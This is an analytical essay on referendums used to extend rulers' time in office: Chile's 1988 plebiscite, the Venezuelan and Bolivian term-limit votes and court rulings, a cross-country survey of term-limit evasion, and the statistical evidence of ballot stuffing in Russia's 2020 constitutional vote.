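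The electoral court, the Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones, confirmed the result a month later. According to its *Sentencia Plebiscito 1988* (1988), the court's members, three Supreme Court judges and a lawyer, reviewed the returns from 22,278 tables, recounted ballots by hand in many cases and ruled on 22 complaints. They found 3,967,579 votes for No and 3,119,110 for Yes, with a turnout of 97.6% of registered voters. No won 56% of the valid votes. Pinochet carried only two of the thirteen regions and lost Aysén, in the far south, by seven votes. But he had intended to cancel the vote on the night of the plebiscite, which would have made the court's work largely irrelevant.

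### The night of 5 October

Six days before the 1988 plebiscite, the U.S. embassy in Santiago reported in *The Chilean Plebiscite* (1988) that the opposition largely accepted the procedures and that fraud would matter only in an extremely close race. The next day, Ambassador Harry Barnes warned that Pinochet planned not to interfere if Yes was winning, to use fraud and coercion if the race was very close, and to use violence to stop the vote if No was clearly ahead. Washington warned officials across the Chilean government against this, asked Britain to do the same, and voiced its concern publicly on 3 October.

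Early on the evening of the vote, the government announced that Yes was ahead by 51.3% to 46.5%. At about ten o'clock it stopped publishing results. A high-level military informant later told the CIA that this was part of a plan in which Yes supporters would celebrate their supposed victory in the streets, the opposition would react, and the army would use the clashes as a reason to suspend the vote. The plan required the security forces to leave the centre of Santiago open. In both accounts of what happened next, it failed because a senior officer refused to carry out his part. The informant said the police refused to lift their cordon, while Merloe credits the commander of the Santiago garrison with refusing to order a withdrawal.

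By then some of Pinochet's allies were using the opposition's figures. Andrés Allamand led a right-wing party that had campaigned for the Yes, and the year before he had seen how an independent count worked in the Philippines. He telephoned military officers to tell them that his party would not support a fraud.

Early in the evening the government had cut the other members of the junta off from the official results, which came over the army's network. For several hours they too relied on the No campaign's count, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, an American military intelligence report. Just before one in the morning, the air force commander, General Fernando Matthei, told reporters as he arrived at the presidential palace that the No appeared to have won. He did this to limit what Pinochet could do next.

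Inside, Pinochet had a document ready for the others to sign that would give him extraordinary powers, and he spoke of using them to have the armed forces seize the capital. Fernández, who had approved the 1978 decree and was now interior minister, argued that 43% was a win. Matthei refused to sign and told Pinochet that he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. The police commander and the army's representative then refused too. The report carries a warning that the intelligence was not fully evaluated, and it seems to depend partly on what Matthei told people afterwards, so he may look braver in it than he was. But his remark to the press was public. At two in the morning the government announced that the No had over 53% with almost 72% of the votes counted, and half an hour later Fernández conceded.

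### Why Pinochet needed signatures

Pinochet needed someone else's signature, which is odd for a dictator. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros argues that several rulers who must agree may be able to bind themselves, though a single ruler can't. The usual view, going back to Hobbes and Bodin, is that no dictatorship can do this, because whoever makes a rule can also unmake it. Barros worked largely from the junta's own papers, including verbatim minutes lent to him by a retired officer.

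On his account, Chile was never quite a one-man dictatorship. The army, navy and air force had long been separate services, and soon after the coup their commanders wanted rules to protect them from one another. In 1974 and 1975 Pinochet gained control of the presidency, but the junta kept the power to make laws and decided unanimously. When Pinochet later tried to concentrate more power, the navy and air force commanders stopped him, and the 1980 constitution was part of the settlement. It took away the junta's power to amend the constitution on its own and activated a constitutional court that could rule against the government. To change the rules for the 1988 vote, Pinochet would therefore have had to persuade colleagues who had reasons to keep them.

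The rules may have been only as strong as the commanders' wish to keep them. Barros himself shows that before the constitution took effect, nothing constrained the junta when its members agreed, and the courts did little to protect anyone from the repression that followed the coup. If Matthei and the others had wanted to annul the vote, the Constitutional Tribunal could probably have done little that night. Still, refusing to annul it was much easier than open mutiny, because a commander who refused was defending a constitution that the junta itself had sponsored and could point to an independent count.

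A No vote left the constitution in place, and the commanders kept their posts. The evening after the vote, Pinochet appeared on television in uniform and said that only the choice of a leader had been at stake, not the constitution's principles or timetable (Barros 2002, *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile*). He remained president until March 1990 and commander of the army until March 1998, then became a senator for life. These terms probably also helped persuade the armed forces to accept defeat, but they harmed Chilean democracy. For years the military had a large say in politics, and prosecutors made slow progress against the people responsible for more than 3,000 killings and disappearances.

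### How much of this was luck?

Penadés and Velasco call Chile the most iconic case of a plebiscite leading to democracy, but a misleading one. Dictators almost never lose plebiscites, they argue, and Pinochet lost this one because he miscalculated. They would not conclude from Chile that a fixed date, a clear fallback and an honest count are enough to let the public remove a dictator.

They also doubt that the timetable bound Pinochet as much as it seemed to. Citing Mark Walker, they note that Pinochet could have avoided the vote in several ways, such as holding parliamentary elections or stepping aside for another leader. He took none of them because, as the businessman Orlando Sáenz put it, he "lived in a world of make-believe" in which he would win. If so, the vote went ahead on schedule partly because Pinochet saw no reason to avoid it.

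This is a serious problem for the optimistic reading, but nearly all the safeguards were in place before late September 1988, when polls showed the No pulling ahead. Until then, each safeguard must have looked low-risk to a government that expected to win, and an honest victory would have been worth much more abroad than another vote like the one in 1980. By the time Pinochet's advisers realised that he would probably lose, the registers were full, the volunteers were trained, and the only options left were crude and required other people's help. A public can't count on an incumbent being overconfident, but it doesn't have to if the safeguards exist before the incumbent takes office, when it has no power to block them.

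Most of what the opposition used in 1988 could go into such a design:

- a date that the incumbent can't move, and a fallback that people can live with;
- a register of voters, and a court to supervise the vote;
- equal airtime;
- the right to watch every count and copy every results sheet.

Another provision would send the results directly to whoever has to enforce them. The Chilean commanders got the results from the opposition only because the No campaign had built its own network.

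Division within the ruling group is harder to design. A constitution can require several bodies to consent before anyone suspends a vote, and that would be well worth doing. But Chile's commanders led separate services that were much older than the junta and had their own troops, traditions and career ladders. Bodies that the incumbent had created or staffed might not have behaved the same way. The army's own representative did refuse Pinochet that night, but only after Matthei had spoken.

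Other factors were beyond any designer's control. Sixteen parties that had quarrelled for years stayed together for one campaign. The United States, which had supported the 1973 coup, now wanted Pinochet gone and had good informants in his army. The margin was also large. If the No had led by only one or two points, the independent counts would have been less decisive, Fernández would have had a better argument than Pinochet's 43% of the vote, and Pinochet could have tried fraud, the plan Barnes described for a close race.

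## Venezuela and Bolivia: what became of a No

A term-extension referendum is a public vote on changing a constitution so that the sitting ruler may stay longer. President Hugo Chávez of Venezuela lost one in 2007, and President Evo Morales of Bolivia lost one in 2016. Unlike Pinochet, both found a way to stand again. Chávez held a second referendum and won, while Morales's allies went to court. They had time to look for another route because Chávez had about five years of his term left after the No vote and Morales had almost four.

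### Venezuela, December 2007

Chávez won re-election in December 2006 with almost 63% of the vote. The constitution allowed only two consecutive six-year terms, so he could not stand in 2012. In August 2007 he proposed changing 33 of the constitution's 350 articles. The National Assembly, which his followers controlled because the opposition had boycotted the last legislative election, added changes to 36 more.

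The package would have lengthened the president's term to seven years and removed the limit on his re-election, according to *‘Not That Way, Commander’*, an analysis from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano. It also promised a six-hour working day and social security for the self-employed. The measures were again bundled, though voters could answer separately on two blocks of articles. Late in the campaign, Chávez turned the vote into a plebiscite on himself by announcing that anyone who voted No was voting against him.

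No won narrowly on both blocks. The Carter Center (2007), an American organisation that observes elections, reported that Chávez accepted the result on television as soon as the electoral council announced it. But the political scientist David Altman recalls in *Voting until you get the result you want* that Chávez promised that same night to try again "as many times as necessary".

Chávez had reason to think he could win. The No side got only about 230,000 more votes than the opposition had in the 2006 presidential election, while the Yes side got 2.9 million fewer than Chávez had. Most of the missing supporters had probably stayed at home. McCoy judged in *Venezuela Reins in, Doesn’t Reject, Hugo Chávez* that most of his supporters were still loyal to him but had refused to treat the reforms as a loyalty test. Some governors and mayors on his side had worked against the package, which offered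 unlimited re-election only to the president.

### What changed by February 2009

Oil prices fell in 2008, and Chávez wanted a second vote before the economy suffered. But almost 66% of Venezuelans rejected unlimited re-election for the president, as did nearly a third of his own supporters, according to Penfold's *The Constitutional Referendum in Venezuela*. So in January 2009 Chávez extended the proposal to governors, mayors and legislators, as one of his allied parties had demanded.

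| | December 2007 | February 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 69 articles in two blocks | Five articles |
| Who could seek re-election without limit | The president | Everyone in elected office |
| Public money for the campaigns | Yes, for both sides | None |
| Abstention | About 44% | 30% |
| Yes | 49.3% and 49.0% | 54.9% |
| No | 50.7% and 51.0% | 45.1% |

(The 2007 results are from a count of 94% of the ballots.)

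The second proposal dropped the plans for a socialist economy, which had worried some voters, and gave local politicians a personal reason to campaign for a Yes. The ballot question described the change as an expansion of political rights. Compared with 2007, the Yes vote rose by more than 40% and the No vote by about 15%. Vote totals can't show what individuals did, but these suggest that Chávez won mainly by turning out supporters who hadn't voted in 2007, and that few No voters changed their minds.

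The campaign was also less fair. The electoral council withheld the public funding it had given both sides in 2007, kept the register closed to new voters and let the government use state resources freely. The opposition had just spent its money on regional elections. Penfold thinks this imbalance was decisive. Real Instituto Elcano's *Second-time Lucky* gives it weight but also points to Chávez's popularity, which most polls put above 50%. The margin was about 1.1 million votes, and nobody knows how many of them a fair campaign would have changed.

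### A ban on asking again

Under Article 345 of Venezuela's constitution, if voters reject a "constitutional reform", nobody may present it to the National Assembly again in the same constitutional period. But the constitution sets no such ban for a separate procedure called "amendment", which Chávez's allies used in 2009.

Twelve days before the vote, the Supreme Tribunal's constitutional chamber (Sala Constitucional) ruled that this was lawful even if the amendment had exactly the same content as the rejected reform. It reasoned that the ban covers proposals presented "to the National Assembly", whereas amendments go straight to the electoral council. This reasoning was odd because the Assembly had itself approved the amendment on 14 January, as the chamber acknowledged in its ruling.

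The Venezuelan jurist Brewer-Carías (2009) argued that the court had misunderstood the purpose of the ban, which was to protect a decision by voters. Once voters had refused a change, he wrote, the government could not keep asking them to vote on it again in the same period. He also thought the Assembly had added the other offices partly to make the proposal look different from the one voters had rejected.

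Under Brewer-Carías's reading, the ban might well have preserved the result of the No vote. The court took "constitutional period" to mean the Assembly's term, so Chávez would have had to wait until that term ended in January 2011 to try another reform. He would still have had time before the 2012 election, but a reform needed two-thirds of the Assembly, and his party lost its two-thirds majority in the September 2010 elections.

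Much of the rest of the 2007 package became law without another referendum. Civilis, a Venezuelan human rights group, compared the rejected text with later legislation and found the content of 57 of the 69 articles in ordinary law. The No still had some value, because without a referendum, Altman argues, the government's huge majority in the Assembly would have passed the 2007 reform fairly easily. Voters in the region were also often willing to say No. Altman counts 109 popular votes that Latin American authorities launched over about forty years, and voters rejected 45 of them.

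### Bolivia: a No undone in court

Bolivia's 2009 constitution allows a president one consecutive re-election. Morales, who had governed since 2006, won again in 2009. In 2013 the Constitutional Tribunal decided that his first term did not count because it had begun under the old constitution, so he stood again in 2014 and won. On 21 February 2016 his government asked voters to change Article 168 so that he could stand again in 2019. Just over 51% voted No.

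His party did not hold a second referendum. In 2017 one senator and eleven deputies asked the tribunal to remove the limits instead, and it did so on 28 November, in Tribunal Constitucional Plurinacional's *Sentencia Constitucional Plurinacional 0084/2017* (2017). The legal scholar Nocera discusses the ruling in *Contradicciones constitucionales*. The argument ran as follows:

1. The American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds Bolivia, protects the right to vote and to stand for office.
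2. The treaty lists grounds on which a law may restrict that right, such as age, nationality or a criminal conviction. Having already served two terms is not on the list.
3. Bolivia's constitution gives priority to human rights treaties where they are more generous than its own text.
4. The limits in the electoral law are therefore void, and the limits in the constitution itself do not apply.

If this reading were right, the 2016 referendum would have been pointless, because Morales could have stood whichever way people voted. His government evidently did not think so when it called the vote. The reading also treats the list in the treaty as complete, although a term limit is a different kind of rule from, say, a ban on a particular opponent. A term limit applies to everyone who has held the office, and it exists because holding the office gives a candidate advantages over everyone else.

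The tribunal was not well placed to resist the government. The legislature chooses the candidates for the bench, and voters then elect judges from among them for a single six-year term (International Commission of Jurists [ICJ], 2024). Morales's party controlled the legislature that had picked the candidates. A court's origins can be a reason to worry, but they do not settle how it will behave. Chile's Constitutional Tribunal also owed its existence to Pinochet's regime, yet its rulings made his plebiscite harder to rig.

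Morales ran again in October 2019. The electoral authority stopped publishing its quick count for almost a day, and when it resumed, his lead had reached about the ten points he needed to avoid a run-off. Auditors from the Organization of American States reported deliberate manipulation, while other researchers disputed the statistical evidence. After three weeks of protests and a police mutiny, the army's commander suggested that Morales resign. He resigned and left the country, in what his supporters still call a coup. The 2016 No vote had opposed only another term for Morales, not his party's programme, and in 2020 the party won the presidency comfortably with a different candidate, Luis Arce.

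### Seven years to restore a result

In June 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the treaty, rejected the Bolivian tribunal's reasoning. Its advisory opinion OC-28/21 (later analysed by Bolivia's state attorney's office, the Procuraduría General del Estado) held that unlimited re-election is not a human right, that states may forbid it, and that allowing it for presidents is contrary to representative democracy. Yet that September the Bolivian tribunal again refused to annul its 2017 ruling, according to Los Tiempos (2021).

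In December 2023 the tribunal reversed its position, ruling that nobody may serve more than two presidential terms, consecutive or not, and that indefinite re-election "is not a human right", according to EFE's *Tribunal de Bolivia impide reelección indefinida y saca de contienda a Morales*. Centroamérica 360 quotes the tribunal calling the limit a suitable way to stop one person from holding power indefinitely. By then Morales and Arce were rivals for their party's nomination, and Morales called the decision political. The judges extended their own expiring terms that same month, which weakened their case.

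A clarification in November 2024 repeated that no one could have a third term. One senator allied with Morales said she would defy "a tribunal that is not independent", according to JURIST's *Bolivia court bars discontinuous presidential terms to end Morales’ election bid* (2024). The Tribunal Constitucional Plurinacional later ruled that Morales had used up his one re-election in 2009 and should not have stood in 2014 either. *La doctrina del constitucionalismo abusivo y el Tribunal Constitucional Plurinacional de Bolivia* (Calderon Vargas, 2026) examines the tribunal's record from 2013 to 2025 as a case of "abusive constitutionalism", the use of constitutional procedures to weaken democracy.

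So the No of 2016 took effect again after almost eight years, but Morales had already run in the election it should have kept him out of. The matter is still unsettled. In August 2026 he was preparing to campaign for the 2030 election, and an ally proposed a referendum on the single question of whether Morales should be a candidate again, according to Los Tiempos' *Evo instruye a seguidores hacer campaña por su candidatura* (2026). In June 2026 the tribunal had only four members left and could not decide cases on their merits, as eju.tv's *TCP no podrá emitir fallo de fondo sobre ley* (2026) reported.

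### The arithmetic of asking again

Suppose a proposal has a 30% chance of passing each time it goes to a vote, the proposer can try again after a No, and a single Yes is permanent. The chance that it fails three times in a row is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that it passes within three votes is about 66%. More generally, if *q* is the chance of a Yes at each vote, the chance of at least one Yes in *n* votes is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

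| Number of votes | *q* = 10% | *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |

This assumes that the votes are independent, which real votes are not. If opinion and turnout never changed, a proposal that failed once would fail every time. If each No discouraged supporters, so that the chance of passing fell from 30% to 20% and then 10%, the chance of winning at least one of the three votes would be about 50%. But a ruler who controls the timing and wording may improve his chances with each attempt. If they rose from 30% to 40% and then 50%, his chance of winning at least once would be 79%. Venezuela looks more like this last case, since Chávez changed the question and called the second vote while the opposition was short of money.

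A waiting period lowers the overall chance of a Yes by reducing the number of attempts. If each vote has a 30% chance of passing, voting every two years for ten years gives five attempts and an 83% chance of a Yes. Voting every five years gives two attempts and a 51% chance, and a ten-year ban on re-asking leaves one attempt and a 30% chance. A long wait also gives opinion time to change, so a later Yes is better evidence of what people want. But given unlimited time and a constant 30% chance, the proposal will almost certainly pass eventually, however long the wait. Only a permanent ban or a reversible Yes prevents that.

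None of this covers Bolivia's route, which was through the courts. Suppose there is only one vote, with a 30% chance of a Yes, but the proposer has an even chance of persuading a court to overturn a No. The proposer's overall chance of success is 30% plus half of the remaining 70%, or 65%, almost the same as with three votes. A rule against repeat votes would not have protected Bolivia's No, because there was no second vote. Dixon and Landau, in *Constitutional End Games*, warn that making term limits harder to amend can increase the pressure on presidents to get around them in other ways, including through the courts.

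### May voters change their minds?

There is a good case for allowing a second vote. People learn, circumstances change, and a generation that refused something has no obvious right to refuse it for the next. The Sala Constitucional argued similarly in 2009, describing societies as constantly changing and interpreting limits on popular participation narrowly. More than 6.3 million Venezuelans voted Yes in 2009, compared with about 4.5 million who had voted No in 2007, and it is hard to see why the smaller group should have had the last word.

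But if voters may change their minds after a No, they may also do so after a Yes, so both sides should have the right to call a new vote. Repetition would then no longer favour the proposer. If each result replaces the one before, a proposal with a 30% chance of passing each vote has a 30% chance of being in force after any given vote, however many have been held. However, a ruler who wins more time in office may use it to bias the next vote, so the chance may not stay at 30%.

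After the 2009 referendum removed term limits, Venezuela's opposition could in principle have asked the country to restore them. Either 30% of the Assembly's members or 15% of registered voters could start an amendment. A voter petition required about 2.5 million signatures, less than half the number of No votes in 2009. But the opposition would have needed cooperation from the same electoral council and court that had helped Chávez.

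After the opposition won the Assembly in December 2015, it proposed an amendment to shorten the term of Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. A group of citizens asked the Sala Constitucional to stop what they called a constitutional fraud, and in April 2016 it ruled that no amendment could cut short a term already under way. In October the electoral council suspended the opposition's drive for a recall vote, which the constitution also allowed. The court had read limits on popular votes narrowly in 2009, when Chávez wanted a vote, but it was much less permissive when the opposition wanted one.

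A different remedy is to let voters change term limits whenever they like, but only for future presidents. Dixon and Landau discuss such a rule and think that proposals like it have promise but also raise design problems. One weakness is that a president with enough votes could try to repeal the rule first. Still, a president would have much less to gain from asking voters again. Under this rule, Chávez could have proposed in 2009 to end term limits only from his successor onwards, and it seems unlikely that he would have done so.

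## Term-extension votes since 2000, and Russia's vote of 2020

Few presidents who want to stay past a term limit lose a referendum over it, as Chávez and Morales did. Many avoid a referendum altogether, and some give up before a vote. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Mila Versteeg and colleagues (2020) counted all these outcomes, including the failed attempts that earlier surveys had left out. They followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries whose terms were due to end between 2000 and August 2018.

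About a third of the presidents who reached their term limit tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. The essay lists 60 attempts, which is closer to a quarter of 234, so the one-third figure presumably excludes presidents who left office early. Two-thirds of the attempts succeeded. All the presidents who tried looked for a route that was at least arguably legal rather than simply ignoring the constitution, because it is easy to tell when a term limit has been broken.

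| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Ask a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Postpone the election | 3 | 3 |

Leaders have tried methods other than amendment too rarely for their success rates to mean much. The best-known leader to succeed by using a successor he could control is Vladimir Putin, for whom Dmitry Medvedev held the Russian presidency from 2008 to 2012.

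All 16 attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, but only 4 of the 15 attempts to add one more term did. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because presidents strong enough to abolish the limit do so, while those less sure of their position ask for one more term. They don't think that asking for more makes a Yes more likely.

### Protests and courts

Fifteen of the 40 amendment attempts failed, 12 of them because the president met unexpected resistance. Four of those 12 presidents backed down quickly. The other eight pressed on, often by harassing their opponents, and caused serious unrest.

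In 2017, Paraguay's president, Horacio Cartes, looked likely to win an amendment that would let him run again. His party had solid majorities in both chambers of Congress, and two former presidents from other parties supported the change because they wanted to run again too. After the Senate passed the amendment, close to 3,000 people protested in the capital. Protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, and one of them died in clashes with the police. The Catholic Church also opposed the plan, and Cartes first announced in a letter to the archbishop that he was giving it up.

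Courts did much less. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court in the survey to halt an attempt, when it stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Niger's court tried and failed. In 30% of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay, as Bolivia's did. Versteeg and colleagues conclude that opponents should build broad coalitions and protest instead of relying on judges.

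That advice is plausible, but the survey can't show how much the protests achieved by themselves. People may be more willing to protest when a president already looks weak, and a weak president is more likely to fail anyway. Courts may also have deterred some presidents from trying, which would leave no failed attempt to count.

In Paraguay, Burkina Faso and Zambia, opponents stopped the president before he could hold a popular vote. This matters when interpreting referendum results, because the extensions that reached the ballot probably had more support, or weaker opponents, than those that presidents merely considered.

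### What the ballots returned

| Vote | What the ruler stood to gain | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan, 2003 | Two more seven-year terms for Emomali Rahmon | 93% Yes |
| Rwanda, 2015 | A third term for Paul Kagame, and possibly two more after that | 98.9% Yes |
| Russia, 2020 | Two more terms for Putin | 77.9% Yes on 68% turnout |
| Guinea, 2025 | A longer presidential term, and a way for the military leader to stand | 89% Yes on 88% turnout |
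| Kazakhstan, 2026 | Possibly a fresh count of terms for Kassym-Jomart Tokayev | 87.2% Yes on 73% turnout |

Referendums in Belarus in 2004, Azerbaijan in 2009, Egypt in 2019 and Uzbekistan in 2023 also produced large official majorities for changes that let the president stay in office longer.

The agreement that ended Tajikistan's civil war in 1997 limited presidents to a single seven-year term, so that the Islamist side would have a chance at the office. Rahmon would have had to leave in 2006. The 2003 referendum raised the limit to two terms and counted only future ones. That Yes vote left Rahmon free to ask for more, and another referendum in 2016 removed the limit altogether.

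Under Rwanda's constitution, three-quarters of each chamber of parliament could change most provisions, but a change to the president's term also needed a majority in a referendum. This requirement did not stop Kagame. About 3.6 million people, out of some six million voters, signed petitions asking parliament to let him run again, and lawmakers reported finding only ten people opposed. After the referendum, Kagame told the country, "You requested me to lead the country again after 2017." The referendum requirement was meant to restrain him, but it let him present another term as the public's request. He may well have been very popular after years of recovery and growth, but his party controlled parliament and kept a close watch on local life, so the petitions are not independent evidence of his popularity.

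Even a victory may not keep a president in office. In Guinea, President Alpha Condé used a new constitution to run for a third term, and soldiers overthrew him in 2021. Their leader, General Mamady Doumbouya, promised not to stand for president. In September 2025 the junta held a referendum on its own constitution, which lengthened the presidential term from five to seven years. *Manipulated Referendums*, from the Center for Democracy Studies Aarau, reports virtually no campaign for a No vote. Doumbouya won the presidency later that year. Military governments also held constitutional referendums in Mali and Chad in 2023 and in Gabon in 2024. Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues (2026), in *The World of Referendums*, see these votes as support for Penadés and Velasco's finding that military rulers are more likely than civilian dictators to call plebiscites.

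### The votes of 2026

On 15 March 2026 Kazakhstan voted on an entirely new constitution in a single question. The government had published the draft on 12 February, so opponents had a month to read it, organise and campaign. Turnout had to reach 50%. Radio Svoboda's *В Казахстане на референдуме поддержали новую Конституцию* (2026) reported that police detained several journalists on voting day and that Tokayev named 15 March as the new Constitution Day before officials had announced the result.

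The old constitution limited Tokayev to one seven-year term ending in 2029. Analysts think he could now argue that the new one restarts the count, according to WTOP News' *Kazakhstan’s new constitution cementing president’s grip on power approved in a referendum* (2026). All five attempts of this kind in the survey by Versteeg and colleagues succeeded. Tokayev has not yet made the argument, so the case is only a possible term extension. The new constitution also restored the post of vice president and defined marriage as a union of a man and a woman, and voters had to accept or reject it as a whole.

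Preliminary regional results in Qazinform's *Referendum on new Constitution declared valid* ranged from 71% Yes in Almaty, the largest city, to 94% in the Pavlodar region. Almaty's lower figure could reflect stronger opposition, a more honest count or both.

Guinea-Bissau's military authorities held a referendum in August 2026 on a constitution that gives the president more power, less than ten months after taking power in a coup. The electoral commission reported 70% Yes and turnout above 50%. Opposition parties had called for a boycott, and one of their leading politicians said very few people had taken part, according to allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Referendum Tests Democratic Future* (2026). Abstention was probably a better guide to dissent than the No vote, as in Napoleon's plebiscites, so officials had a reason to inflate the turnout.

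Other rulers did not hold a referendum. Nicaragua's legislature voted unanimously for seven-year terms in September 2026, in the first of two required votes, according to Diario Co Latino's *Nicaragua aprueba reforma constitucional que amplía mandatos a 7 años* (2026). In El Salvador, a constitutional change had already allowed indefinite re-election, and President Nayib Bukele registered to run for a third consecutive term in 2027, according to La Nación's *Bukele buscará un tercer mandato consecutivo en 2027 en El Salvador* (2026). A president who controls enough of the legislature may see no need to risk a popular vote.

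Costa Rica's rules make that risk hard to reach. In November 2026 its ruling party faced questions about whether it would seek a referendum on presidential re-election. It would first need 38 votes in the 57-seat Congress, according to Pacheco (2026), in *¿Llevará el oficialismo la reelección presidencial a referéndum?*

### A vote that Russia did not have to hold

In 2020, Putin insisted on a popular vote on his changes to the Russian constitution, even though the amendments required only the approval of parliament and the regional legislatures.

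Putin first proposed amendments on 15 January, in his annual address to parliament. One added later, during a consultation period that lasted until March, limited every president to two terms but did not count the terms Putin had already served. He had been due to leave in 2024, and this "zeroing" clause let him stand twice more and possibly remain until 2036.

Parliament approved the package in March, so the popular vote came after the main decision, as it had in France in 1804, when Napoleon was already emperor. The authorities had planned the vote for April but postponed it because of Covid-19. It ran for a week and ended on 1 July.

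Voters had to accept or reject all 206 amendments in a single question. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2020) explain in *Suspect peaks in Russia's “referendum” results* that the vote was not legally a referendum, so officials could write special rules for it. The rules were officially meant to reduce infection, but they also allowed makeshift polling stations in streets and on the grounds of private and public organisations, where independent observers had difficulty monitoring the voting.

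Almost 60 million people, about four-fifths of the official total, voted before the main day, according to Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs. In September 2019, less than a year before the vote, the head of Russia's electoral commission had proposed abolishing early voting because it was nearly impossible to control.

Opponents disagreed about whether to vote No or boycott. The Communist Party had abstained in the final parliamentary vote but campaigned for a No, while much of the liberal opposition favoured staying away. A boycott avoided legitimising an unfair vote, but it also reduced the number of No votes and so made it easier for Yes to win.

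### Why a voter might accept a clause he dislikes

Besides the zeroing clause, the package included promises of annual pension increases and a minimum wage no lower than the cost of subsistence. Other clauses defined marriage as the union of a man and a woman, protected "historical truth", and barred many officials from holding foreign citizenship or foreign bank accounts. Chaisty and Whitefield (2023) argue in *Building voting coalitions in electoral authoritarian regimes* that the authorities chose these measures to attract people beyond Putin's loyal supporters.

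This is bundling, and simple numbers show how it works. Suppose a voter values the pension guarantee at +3 and the zeroing clause at −2. The package is worth +1 to him, so he votes Yes. In a separate vote on the zeroing clause he would vote No. Now imagine an electorate of three groups:

| Group | Share of voters | Pension guarantee | Zeroing | Package | Vote on package |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
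| Loyal supporters | 30% | +1 | +3 | +4 | Yes |
| Pension voters | 40% | +3 | −2 | +1 | Yes |
| Opponents | 30% | +1 | −4 | −3 | No |

The package can win 70% of the vote without lies, fear or miscounted ballots, even though 70% of voters would reject the zeroing clause by itself.

The example depends on what pension voters expect if the No side wins. If they think parliament would guarantee their pensions anyway, the guarantee is no longer a reason to vote Yes, and the package is worth −2 to them. A ruler who controls parliament could often pass the popular measures separately, so bundling works best when voters don't think of this or don't believe he would do it.

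Adding more measures can also backfire. If a marriage clause is worth −2 to some of the pension voters, the package falls from +1 to −1 for them and they switch to No. Chaisty and Whitefield call the task of avoiding such clashes "harmonizing". The Kremlin had an advantage here because its opponents were divided. The Communists liked many of the social and patriotic amendments that liberals disliked.

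Chaisty and Whitefield surveyed a nationally representative sample of Russians immediately after the vote. They conclude that, even allowing for widespread fraud, the Kremlin succeeded because the extra amendments won over people outside Putin's core support. A 2020 analysis from the Kennan Institute, an American research centre on Russia, also reports polls in which voters' main concern was their own welfare. Surveys are less reliable in an authoritarian country, where some people may hide a No vote or give a safer reason for a Yes. But bundling also has a drawback for the ruler, because if people voted for their pensions, the result is poor evidence that they wanted Putin until 2036.

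The campaign made this ambiguity worse. Putin's name was almost absent from advertisements and television reports about the vote, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Election Monitors Find 'Unprecedented' Levels Of Fraud In Russian Vote*. After the vote, his press secretary called the result "a de facto triumphant referendum on trust in Putin", which treated even votes cast for higher pensions as endorsements of the president.

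### How added ballots change the figures

Officially, 77.92% voted Yes on a turnout of 67.97%. Statisticians suspected fraud because turnout and the Yes share rose together across polling stations.

Take a station with 1,000 registered voters. Suppose 450 of them vote, 270 for Yes and 180 for No, so turnout is 45% and the Yes share is 60%. Officials then add Yes ballots:

| Yes ballots added | Turnout | Yes share |
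|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 60% |
| 100 | 55% | 67% |
| 200 | 65% | 72% |
| 300 | 75% | 76% |

Every added ballot raises both turnout and the Yes share, because the total grows while the No votes stay at 180. If 300 more people had really voted and split the same way as the first 450, turnout would also have been 75%, but the Yes share would have stayed at 60%.

Kobak and colleagues plotted Russia's 96,765 polling stations by turnout and Yes share and found two clusters. One was centred at about 43% turnout and 65% Yes. The other had turnout of 70% or more and a Yes share of 75% or more. The official national result fell between them, where there were relatively few stations.

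Sergey Shpilkin, a Russian election analyst and one of the three researchers, uses patterns like this to estimate the number of added votes. In outline, he treats the low-turnout cluster as honest and assumes that real voters elsewhere split in about the same way. He then uses the No votes to estimate how many genuine Yes votes there should have been.

The official figures allow a rough version of the calculation:

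1. No voters made up about 14.4% of the registered electorate.
2. If real voters split 65 to 35, that many No voters should go with genuine Yes voters equal to about 26.7% of the electorate.
3. The official Yes vote was about 53% of the electorate, which leaves an excess of about 26 percentage points.
4. In an electorate of about 109 million, this is nearly 29 million votes.

Shpilkin's own figures are lower, and they differ between reports. Two days after the vote, The Moscow Times (2020) reported his estimate of up to 22 million fraudulent votes, which he called unprecedented in recent Russian elections. Meduza (2020) put the number at over 20 million and real turnout at about 45%. A Kennan Institute blog post put genuine Yes votes at about 31 million, or 29% of all registered voters, with more than 26 million left unexplained. In a later comparison, Re: Russia (2024) gave 27 million.

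These numbers are sensitive to the assumed split. In the rough calculation above, a real split of 67 to 33 would reduce the excess to about 26 million, and a split of 70 to 30 to about 21 million. So "more than 20 million" is safer than any exact figure, and even that depends on the method being sound.

### Could honest votes look the same?

The main objection is that turnout and support for the government may rise together without fraud. Villages, for example, might have stronger social ties and more loyal voters than big cities. The 300 extra Yes votes in the example above could also have come from real supporters whose employers organised transport to the polls, and the station's figures would be identical. The method can't distinguish ballot stuffing from a very effective effort to turn out one side's supporters, or from pressure on public employees.

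Critics, including Vladimir Churov, who headed the electoral commission, have made versions of this argument about earlier Russian elections. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov conceded in an earlier paper, *Integer Percentages as Electoral Falsification Fingerprints* (2014), that social or geographical differences could in principle explain the usual anomalies, so they looked for a pattern that such differences could not easily produce.

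Polling stations in Russia report numbers of ballots, and percentages are calculated from those numbers. An official with 1,020 ballots who wants to report exactly 85% Yes has to report 867 Yes votes, which is not a round number. Honest stations will sometimes hit a whole percentage by chance, but they should not report 85.0% much more often than 85.3%. If whole percentages appear much more often than chance would produce, officials probably chose the percentages first and then worked out the ballot numbers.

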